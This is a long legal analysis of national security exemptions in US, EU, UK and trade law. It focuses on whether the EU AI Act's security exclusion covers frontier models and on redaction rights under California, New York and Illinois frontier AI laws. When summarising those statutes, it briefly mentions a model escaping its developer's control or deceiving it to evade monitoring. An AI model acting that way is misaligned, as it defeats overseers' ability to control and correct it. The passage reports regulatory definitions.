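This leaves the private review with little practical use. The review begins when the Attorney General swears that disclosure or an open hearing would harm national security, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the government must say nearly the same thing to claim the privilege. The government can therefore usually claim the privilege instead and keep the judge from ruling on the surveillance. The Court did not decide whether Fazaga's case had to end. *State Secrets Sidestep* lists this among the questions both rulings left open, along with how much judges must defer to the government's predictions of harm.

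A successful secrecy claim always excludes the evidence and sometimes ends the lawsuit. Judges dismiss a case if its whole subject is secret, if the plaintiff cannot prove it without the secret evidence, or if the defendant would need that evidence for a valid defence. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said the CIA had abducted him in Macedonia and held him in Afghanistan after mistaking him for someone else. American courts dismissed his lawsuit on secrecy grounds, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2007. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights, hearing his case against Macedonia, found his account proved beyond reasonable doubt.

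The government has less freedom to keep evidence secret when it prosecutes someone. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge replace secret evidence with a summary. If no substitute would give the defendant a fair chance, the government may have to reveal the evidence or drop the charge.

### Deference under Egan and its limits

Government lawyers often support a security claim by citing *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a dispute over one employee's security clearance. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base in Washington State, because of his criminal record and past drinking. It then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could review the Navy's reasons for refusing the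 clearance.

The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to refuse Egan a clearance. Granting a clearance means predicting whether someone might betray a secret, and the Court thought an outside board was badly placed to second-guess that prediction. The board could still check whether the Navy had in fact refused the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether Egan could have moved to a job that did not.

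In the most quoted sentence of *Egan*, the Supreme Court said that "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs. The majority in Zubaydah's case left out the condition about Congress, and Gorsuch argued that Congress had met it by authorising courts to order testimony for foreign proceedings. His example is not strong, because the same statute exempts privileged evidence. The 1974 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, which expressly lets judges inspect classified records, is a clearer example of Congress asking for more review.

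Courts may also hear constitutional claims. Four months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a gay man dismissed by the CIA argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights, although he could not challenge the dismissal under ordinary administrative law. Lower courts have read that ruling narrowly. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear an FBI employee's constitutional claims over the loss of his security clearance.

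*Egan* is therefore good support for an official's judgment about whom to trust with secrets, but much weaker support for a claim that a company or agency does not have to follow a statute.

### EU law: who has to act

Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty leaves national security to the member states, which seems to prevent EU judges from reviewing surveillance. The United Kingdom made this argument in *Privacy International*, a case that a privacy charity brought before Brexit. The case concerned a 1984 British law that let ministers order phone companies to give the intelligence agencies data on everyone's communications, such as who called whom, when and from where.

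The Court of Justice rejected that answer in October 2020, because the orders put duties on private companies, and the directive on electronic communications excludes only the state's own security activities. The directive also lets states restrict privacy to protect national security under certain conditions, which would be pointless if every such restriction were already outside the directive. The Court held that Article 4(2) lets a state define its security interests and choose how to protect them, but that a security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable.

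If an intelligence agency taps a cable with its own equipment and imposes no duty on a company, the directive does not apply, though national law and the European Convention on Human Rights still do. Governments can fairly object that this distinction has little to do with privacy, since a customer loses just as much privacy either way. But the distinction is practical for a reviewer, who can find out whether a company received an order without knowing anything secret about the threat.

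Once EU law applied, the state had to justify the measure as strictly necessary. The Court ruled out the British scheme of handing over everyone's data. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, it considered French and Belgian laws that made companies store the data. It allowed general storage for national security under the conditions described earlier, and defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism.

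The ruling changed French practice less than the privacy groups had hoped. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted that the country faced a continuing serious threat and required the government to reassess that threat regularly. The prime minister then began issuing storage orders for one year at a time.

### Article 346: proving that the exemption is needed

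Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains two further exemptions. A state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and it may take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of or trade in arms. The Court of Justice has required states to prove that they need an exemption, even though the words "it considers" suggest that the state decides for itself.

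*Commission v Austria* (C-187/16), decided in 2018, concerned contracts for printing passports, identity cards and other official documents. Austria had given them to a single private company, the former state printing works, without inviting other bids. Austria argued that forgers or terrorists could exploit leaked information about the security features, and that the authorities could supervise one trusted printer more easily.

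The Court accepted that Austria could decide what its security required, and did not dispute that the information was sensitive. But Austria had to show that it could not protect the information if it held a competition. It could have used a single printer and still chosen that printer by competition, with confidentiality and inspection terms in the contract. Austria had not shown why those precautions would fail, so it lost on the main contracts.

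The arms exemption has a similar limit for dual-use goods. In a 2012 case (C-615/10), the Finnish armed forces had bought a turntable for electromagnetic measurements without following the EU's tendering rules. The Court held that a product with largely similar civilian uses qualifies only if it was designed or substantially modified for military purposes, even if the buyer plans to use it for defence.

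### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade contains a similar phrase. Article XXI lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone else could check such a claim.

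A World Trade Organization panel ruled in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) that it could review a country's use of the trade agreement's security exception. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine its security measures. The panel reasoned that the words "which it considers" in the exception let a country judge whether an action is necessary, but that whether a war or an emergency exists is a matter of fact. If each country could also decide that for itself, listing the circumstances in the agreement would serve no purpose.

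The panel claimed the power to review but applied a lenient test. It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014, citing a UN General Assembly resolution that referred to armed conflict. Russia then only had to identify its security interests in good faith and show that blocking the goods could plausibly protect them, and it won. In 2020, another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's rupture with Qatar was an emergency, but rejected the security defense for refusing to prosecute a pirate broadcaster because it could not see how the refusal protected Saudi security.

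The United States says that each country decides for itself whether it meets every condition of the exception. It argues that no government would have agreed to let trade officials rule on its security, and that a country harmed by a security measure can still seek compensation for lost trade benefits. The second argument is serious because compensation offers a remedy without requiring a panel to assess a threat. However, this approach would also let a government label ordinary protectionism as a security measure.

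In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, saying that imports were weakening industries the country needed for its defence. His defence secretary, James Mattis, had written that the military needed only about 3 percent of American production of each metal. In December 2022 four WTO panels, hearing complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, followed the Russian case in deciding that they could review the use of the security exception. They found that a worldwide surplus of steel and aluminium was not an emergency in international relations.

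The Biden administration rejected the reports and appealed in January 2023. The WTO's Appellate Body had no members to hear the appeal because the United States had blocked appointments for years. A panel report is not binding while an appeal is pending. The tariffs continued, and in 2025 Trump raised both to 50 percent for most countries.

### Closed hearings

When a civil case requires it, a British judge can also hold a closed hearing and read secret evidence without the other party or that party's lawyers present. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, attends to represent the excluded party's interests.

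Parliament extended this procedure to ordinary civil claims in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Former Guantánamo detainees had sued the British government for complicity in their mistreatment, and in *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011) the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not create closed hearings for such claims without Parliament's authority. The government had already settled with the men by then, saying it could not defend itself without revealing secrets. Under the older rule, called public interest immunity, neither side can use a document that is too sensitive to disclose.

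Under the 2013 Act, a judge can allow a closed hearing only if satisfied that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed hearing serves the fair and effective administration of justice. The special advocate reads the secret documents, questions witnesses and can argue that the government should disclose more. But once the advocate has read the documents, they may not discuss the case with the excluded party without the court's permission. If a secret report places the claimant in Kabul on a day when he was in hospital in Leeds, for example, the advocate cannot ask him about it without permission, and so may not learn that the report is wrong.

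Ministers reported five applications for closed hearings under the Act in its first year and roughly fifty in the first five years. That is a tiny share of civil claims, but the cases include some of the most serious accusations against the intelligence agencies. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge who reviewed the procedure for the government in 2022, thought it should continue but recommended improvements. Special advocates complained to him about poor support and the restrictions on talking to the people they represent.

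In *Al Rawi*, Lord Kerr gave the main objection to secret evidence: "Evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." A judge who has read a persuasive secret report may be just as wrong as one who has read nothing, but more confident. The European Court of Human Rights requires the government to tell detained terrorism suspects enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. The UK Supreme Court did not extend this requirement to an immigration officer who challenged the loss of his security clearance.

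For someone suing the government, a closed hearing is worse than an open trial but often better than having the government invoke the state secrets privilege. In the Waycross case, a special advocate could have read the accident report and argued for the release of the pages on the engine. The widows might still have been denied some of the evidence, but an advocate on their side would have seen it.

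### How the forums compare

| Forum and type of claim | Standard of review | Who bears the burden | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US courts, security clearances (*Egan*) | Almost none on the reasons for refusal; some review of procedure | The employee, in practice | The refusal stands |
| US courts, state secrets privilege | Reasonable danger of exposing a secret; the judge may not read the evidence | The government, though a weak need for the evidence limits scrutiny | The evidence is unavailable, and the case may end |
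| US courts, freedom of information | Fresh decision in law; deference to plausible explanations in practice | The agency | The record usually stays secret |
| WTO panels, security exception | Factual review of the emergency; plausibility test for the measure | The country using the exception | Russia won; the United States lost but blocked the reports by appealing |
| UK courts, closed hearings | The judge reads the secret evidence and decides the claim | The government, to justify closing the hearing | The case continues, but the excluded party may not learn why it lost |
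| EU Court of Justice, data duties on companies | Strict necessity and proportionality | The state | Limits on blanket orders, with room for temporary ones |
| EU Court of Justice, Article 346 | Whether a less restrictive measure would protect the same interest | The state | The exemption fails if ordinary rules with confidentiality terms would work |

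## The EU AI Act: whether its national security exclusion covers a frontier model

Austria lost its passport-printing case because it could not show why ordinary rules would fail to protect its secrets. The security exclusion in the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires no such proof. The Act does not apply to an AI system that a company sells exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if complying would be easy and harmless. But the exclusion mentions only AI systems, and the Act regulates the models inside them separately. No EU court appears to have decided whether the exclusion also covers those models.

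### What a model developer owes

Under Recital 97 of the Act, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The trained network behind a chatbot is a model, and the chatbot is a system. Most of the Act regulates systems according to their use, such as hiring or policing. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's first draft did not cover these models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added them later.

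The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computational operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

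| Duty | Which general-purpose models | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model | All, except some open-source models without systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information about the model's capabilities and limits | All, with the same exception | Companies that build products on the model |
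| Summary of the training content | All | The public |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | All | Nobody automatically |
| Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | Models with systemic risk | The AI Office, mainly through the documentation |
| Reports of serious incidents | Models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Models with systemic risk | The AI Office, if it asks |

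Even when the Act applies in full, the public sees little of the safety evidence. It can read the training summary and the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish. Most of the rest goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An exclusion would therefore deprive the public of the training summary and the model's entry on the list, and the AI Office of nearly everything it could require the developer to reveal.

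Article 78 of the Act obliges officials who receive such material to protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information. A defence ministry may still not want an office in Brussels to hold a description of its model's weaknesses, since every extra copy can leak. That risk is a much stronger reason to limit what the developer hands over than to let it skip the evaluation.

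These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission alone enforces them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Reading Article 2(3)

Under the main sentence of the exclusion, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to its first user or, if it was built in-house, starting to use it.

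The word "exclusively" keeps dual-use products under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers a face-recognition system to both police forces and national security bodies. The company must comply with the Act because police work does not count as national security. The guidelines also adopt the Court of Justice's definition of national security, which the Court has held does not cover road safety or the administration of justice. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, are also subject to the Act.

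"Where and in so far" means that the exclusion applies to each sale or use separately. If an intelligence agency and another organisation buy the same face-recognition system, and the agency uses it only to gather intelligence, the Act can cover the other organisation's use but not the agency's. The company that sold the system still has to comply.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that this contradicts the Court's surveillance rulings, which confined the security exemption to activities of the state itself. The conflict is less clear than she suggests, because those rulings rested partly on the wording of one directive, and EU legislators can choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. Her objection is stronger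 against a government that tries to apply the exclusion more broadly than its wording allows.

Article 2(3) also excludes systems not supplied in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for these purposes. For example, an American company might analyse satellite photographs on its own servers and send the results to a European army.

Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, says that if anyone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The organisation responsible for the use must make sure that the system complies, and the European Commission adds that the organisation must check this beforehand. That may be hard for a police force that borrows a system from the army, because the force may have no record of how the developer trained it. A developer that expects any civilian use should therefore keep those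 records from the start.

The recital's opening sentence leaves out "exclusively", and a developer might cite this omission to argue for a wider exclusion. That argument would probably fail because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The same recital also later confirms that systems sold for both security and civilian purposes fall under the Act.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the security exclusion. The European Parliament voted for the Omnibus on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which marks the amendments, shows new wording in the paragraphs on regulated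 products and data protection, but none in those on security or research.

### Whether "AI systems" includes models

The security exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. Article 2(6), by contrast, excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8), on research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, also mentions both. Lawyers normally assume that such a difference within one article is deliberate. On that reading, a company that supplies a frontier model only to armed forces must still evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even though the finished military system is outside the Act.

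The drafting history makes an accidental omission less likely, although one is possible because the security exclusion is older than the chapter on models. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a briefing by a civil-society group, reproduces the Council's 2021 compromise text, in which the research exclusions also covered only AI systems. The negotiators later added models to both research exclusions. They also rewrote the security exclusion but still limited it to systems. They may still have overlooked the point, or decided not to reopen a sentence that had been difficult to agree on.

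A military developer has a better argument in another sentence of Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems and preserves the member states' national security powers, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. A contractor that trains a model on a ministry's orders could argue that it is such an entity and that reporting to Brussels would interfere with the state's powers. Given the Court's surveillance rulings, though, it would probably have to explain how a particular duty interferes. It might be able to do that for a duty to hand over test results showing which attacks the model fails to detect, but hardly for a duty to keep hackers out of its servers.

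Most weapons software is not general-purpose, which limits the seemingly odd cases where a weapon is exempt but the software inside it is regulated. The European Commission gives the example of a model that used 10²⁴ operations in training but can only transcribe speech. The chapter on models does not cover it because its abilities are too narrow, and the same would be true of a model that only steers a missile. A model that can write code, plan attacks and answer questions about biology is different, because a thief could misuse it whoever the original customer was.

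The Commission has not settled whether the exclusion covers a frontier model. Its guidelines on prohibited practices discuss the exclusion only in terms of AI systems, and the exclusion is not among the four topics that its guidelines on general-purpose models set out to address. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Scholars have not filled the gap either. Laag's master's thesis from around the end of 2024, *Beyond the Scope?*, found no case law on the Act and hardly any literature on the exclusion. Both Laag and Vogiatzoglou concentrate on surveillance and policing. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Pistillo examines the research exclusions in detail, but to ask whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally, which he also considers an open question.

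A test case could arise if the AI Office asked a military contractor for its evaluations and the contractor refused. The Commission could fine the contractor, which could challenge the fine in the EU courts. The government that awarded the contract could also rely on Article 346, as Austria did, but it would have to show that a less drastic precaution would not work.

Such a case may not come soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans on certain AI practices a year after they took effect. Those bans are separate from the duties on models, but Schwab and colleagues report policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

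The wording and drafting history of Article 2(3) better support the reading that its exclusion covers AI systems but not models. A developer can reasonably dispute this only if all its customers are security bodies. Even if the article named models, it would protect only exclusive security use, which rules out a model also sold to the public.

### One model, three users

Suppose a company in the EU trains a language model with 3×10²⁵ operations under a contract with a defence ministry. The model passes the threshold for systemic risk a third of the way through training. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company could argue that Article 2(8) excludes development work before a model reaches the market, so it owes no notification until delivery.

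If the ministry had trained the model itself and kept it, the duties on model developers would not arise, because the ministry would not have placed the model on the market. In this example, however, the company supplies the model for payment, which is the usual way of placing something on the market.

Whether the exclusion applies also depends on what the company delivers. If it delivers a complete system for analysing intelligence reports, that system is outside the Act, and only the status of the model inside it is in dispute. If it delivers only the model, for the ministry's engineers to build on, there is no AI system yet for the exclusion to cover, so the company would have to rely on the sentence about the member states' national security powers.

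A year later the company begins selling access to the same model through a public chatbot. Article 2(3) no longer exempts the company, because the chatbot has civilian users and the model is now on the civilian market, so every duty in the table applies. The company cannot limit its evaluation to what it added for the public version, because the model's dangerous abilities may come from the training the ministry paid for. If its earlier tests are classified and it cannot share them, it will need to run new ones.

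The public summary of the training content may cause more trouble, because it would have to cover any data the ministry supplied. The government could invoke Article 346 for that part of the summary, but it would need to explain why a general description would be harmful. Meanwhile, the ministry can keep using its own system outside the Act.

A police force then subscribes to the chatbot. The Act covers this use even though the model began as a military project, and the rules depend on the task. The Act already bans using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A system that police use to judge the reliability of evidence counts as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, explains that the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. A tool that only tidies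 up meeting minutes would probably face neither the ban nor the high-risk duties.

Calling the project a trial would not necessarily exempt it from the Act. The European Commission describes a town that tests face recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival, and concludes that the test must either comply with the Act or follow the Act's special rules for real-world testing.

The police might instead claim that an intelligence service has asked them to use the chatbot against terrorists. That use could qualify, because the type of entity does not matter and the Court's definition of national security includes preventing terrorism. A reviewer should ask to see the written request and find out whether officers also use the system to investigate burglaries and fraud, since the security use would then not be exclusive.

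### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, then chairing the Council, added national security to the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. Vogiatzoglou writes that the current wording dates from the final stages of the negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission.

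The final text also dropped the word "developed". The exclusion now depends on how people sell and use a system, so a company cannot avoid the Act merely by showing that it built the system for an army.

ECNL and seven other groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, opposed adding national security to the Act's exclusions. ECNL argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security, because the same tool can help investigate a drug gang or a bomb threat. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold as a security product and that, according to ECNL, police forces also used and abused. Under the final text, the Act applies if police use an otherwise excluded AI system, but an outsider may never learn that they have it.

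The groups also warned that governments could revive banned practices by citing national security. The Act's text allows this. It bans the police from identifying faces in public places in real time, apart from narrow exceptions, but the Commission's guidelines confirm that an intelligence agency may do so without being subject to the Act. Other laws may still apply. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data protection law covers such a system if, for example, the personal data originally came from a phone company.

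ECNL proposed that a security exemption should apply only when strictly necessary and proportionate. Governments would then have faced much the same burden of proof as under Article 346.

Recital 24 gives the official reasons for the exclusion. It justifies excluding military systems on the grounds that member states are responsible for defence and that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The reasons given for excluding national security are that it is solely the member states' responsibility, has specific operational needs and is already governed by national rules. Laag supports clearer limits but accepts that agencies need flexibility to stop terrorist attacks and protect infrastructure from hostile states.

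These reasons are persuasive for a targeting system. Many states have a treaty duty to check that a new weapon is lawful, and rules written for consumer products would add little. The reasons are less persuasive for a general-purpose model. The law of war does not require anyone to test whether a model could help a civilian make a pathogen, or to tell the AI Office if someone steals the model.

Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to have a limited effect in practice. Security agencies often depend on commercial developers, and a developer would need a separate product for its security customers to avoid the Act. For a frontier model this would be very expensive, because the developer would have to give up civilian sales or train a second model. The exclusion is most useful to a government willing to pay for a model that is not sold to anyone else.

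### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries well beyond Europe may join the treaty, since Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, five of them in Latin America.

Article 3 of the convention does not require a state to apply it to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This wording is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", so a state could rely on it for a system that also has civilian uses. But unlike the AI Act, the convention requires the exempted activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and to respect the state's democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether, without that condition.

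Vogiatzoglou finds the AI convention's exemption hard to justify, because the Council of Europe's European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. She also notes that EU member states remain bound by that treaty whatever the AI convention exempts. The condition therefore mostly restates their existing duties.

The convention covers activities throughout an AI system's life and has no separate chapter on models, so it does not raise the AI Act's question of whether the exemption covers systems, models or both. In the defence ministry example, the state could leave the whole project outside the convention, but the company might still have to give the AI Office an evaluation of the model under the AI Act.

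## US state laws: what a frontier developer may redact or leave out

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer gives most of its safety evidence to a regulator and very little to the public. California, New York and Illinois rely more on publication. They require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their tests, but let them redact passages to protect national security. No official has to approve a redaction beforehand, and in California and New York no official has an express right to read the redacted text.

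California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The Governor of California (2025) presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact AI policy. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that rewrote it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), that law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor start a year later.

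### Who must publish, and what

All three laws apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. They place the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York and Illinois laws define developers as nongovernmental, so they don't apply to a federal laboratory that trains its own model.

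A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results it treats as dangerous and what it does about them. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

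None of these laws excludes a model because the customer is a military, though the EU's AI Act may. A developer that supplies a frontier model only to the Pentagon still makes it available to a third party for use, so as the laws are worded, it must publish a report.

The laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker does not meet the cyberattack part of this definition, so a developer can leave much of its cyber testing out of the report without redacting anything.

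Developers give some information only to state officials, mainly reports of critical safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An incident usually counts as critical only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, though a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count. A developer may not have to report a model that breaks out of a test and enters someone else's computers if the model doesn't deceive the developer or injure anyone.

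| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Express right to read unredacted publications | Nobody | Nobody, though the office can make further reporting rules | The outside auditor |
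| Yields to federal contract terms | Yes | No such clause | No such clause in the main sections |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

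### Redactions and exclusions

The states' redaction clauses are almost identical. California's clause, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its "trade secrets", its "cybersecurity", "public safety" or "the national security of the United States". The developer may also redact "to comply with any federal or state law". The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same terms.

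A developer that redacts part of its framework under the clause must still follow the framework, publish the rest and report incidents. It must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

An exclusion would remove the duty itself. New York excludes universities from the Act when they do academic research on AI. All three states also have a partial exclusion for federal work, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. Their definitions of catastrophic risk leave out risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government." A developer therefore does not have to assess the danger that the Army will lawfully use its model to attack an enemy's power grid. It still has to assess the danger that the model might escape the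 developer's control, because that risk does not come from government activity.

A contractor might argue that training a model for the Army is a federal activity. The argument looks weak because the term refers to what the government does, and a contractor is a separate company. No court appears to have considered it.

The national security ground gives a private company an unusual power. A developer cannot classify its own test results, but these state laws let it redact them if it decides, without consulting any agency, that national security requires the redaction. The word "necessary" limits this power only if somebody can check how the company uses it.

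The clause covers only documents that a developer "publishes", so it gives the developer no right to redact an incident report that it sends to the state.

### Who can read the hidden text

In California, the company must keep the unredacted original but does not have to show it to anyone. The 2025 version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required a developer to keep the unredacted plan for as long as the model was in use plus five years, and let state officials ask to see it. The 2026 amendment removed the officials' right to ask. New York's new office may still make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but the Act does not specify whether it could demand unredacted copies.

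From 2028, Illinois requires a large developer to hire a private auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid notes and copies. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has complied, and the developer sends the state a redacted copy.

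So an auditor the developer chose and paid can see more than the Illinois Attorney General can. A similar arrangement works in financial auditing, and this one keeps dangerous details out of another government office. But an auditor who thinks a redaction is unjustified has no power under the Act to remove it, and the developer can also redact the auditor's explanation.

An employee might also expose an improper redaction. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing serious risks if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law. New York's Act has no equivalent section.

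Public-records requests won't supply the missing information, because California, Illinois and New York all exempt incident reports from disclosure. California and Illinois also exempt internal-use summaries and reports from employees, and Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers as well. New York's exemption for internal-use summaries cites the wrong section of the Act, which could give a requester an argument for disclosure, though a court may well treat the error as a drafting slip.

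The public will instead get annual reports with anonymized, combined information about incidents. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise national security or a developer's trade secrets.

### The comparison with trade secrets

Developers also have a commercial reason to redact. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and it is valuable because competitors do not have it. A new testing method might qualify, or even the fact that a model has a particular ability. He wrote about draft bills, and some of the access rights he described were dropped, but the enacted laws kept the broad trade secret protection he criticised.

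His main objection is that a legal redaction can still leave the public unable to understand the risk. For example, if competitors could copy a safety test once they knew its basic idea, the developer could redact the whole test.

Other industries have less freedom to withhold information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals can require a company to justify its claim to secrecy, and members of the public may petition to have the claim challenged. Several states have comparable procedures for fracking chemicals. California's Public Resources Code denies trade-secret protection to some health and safety data. Hattingh proposes similar rules for AI, which would stop developers from using trade secrecy to hide what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk and would let the Attorney General contest redactions.

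States that want to add such rules later may face a constitutional problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. The government could not publish, without compensation, pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but it could publish data submitted after the law no longer guaranteed confidentiality. Hattingh worries that today's generous clauses will lead AI companies to expect permanent secrecy, which would strengthen their claims for compensation.

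A company has no property right in national security, so a state could tighten the national security ground for redaction without the risk that comes with tightening the trade secret ground. Hattingh's proposal would leave security redactions alone, and a developer that could no longer call a passage a trade secret might instead say that publishing it would help a foreign enemy. It would therefore be sensible to reform both grounds together.

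### When the work is classified

If a developer's cleared staff test a model on a classified military network, federal law can make it a crime to give the results to anyone without authorisation, including state officials. The developer may redact the results from its public report to comply with federal law.

Classified facts are harder to handle in the report a developer owes the state, because the redaction clause does not cover that report. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, so the developer would have to leave those facts out. It could often still report the date of an incident and give a short unclassified description. Some state officials hold federal clearances, but they could receive the classified facts only if the federal agency also agreed that they needed them.

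Federal supremacy also gives government contractors some protection from state law, even when their work is unclassified. A state may not regulate the federal government directly or single out its contractors for worse treatment. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium production site, to claim compensation for illness. The Court did so because the law imposed costs on the federal government that other employers did not face.

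But contractors do not share all of the government's immunity. In 1990 the Court upheld North Dakota rules that required companies selling alcohol to military bases to report their shipments and label the bottles. The AI laws likewise place a reporting duty on private suppliers, and they treat all large developers alike, whoever their customers are. A contractor would have a better case if a state used its law to obstruct a federal decision. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that California's ban on private immigration detention centres was probably invalid for that reason.

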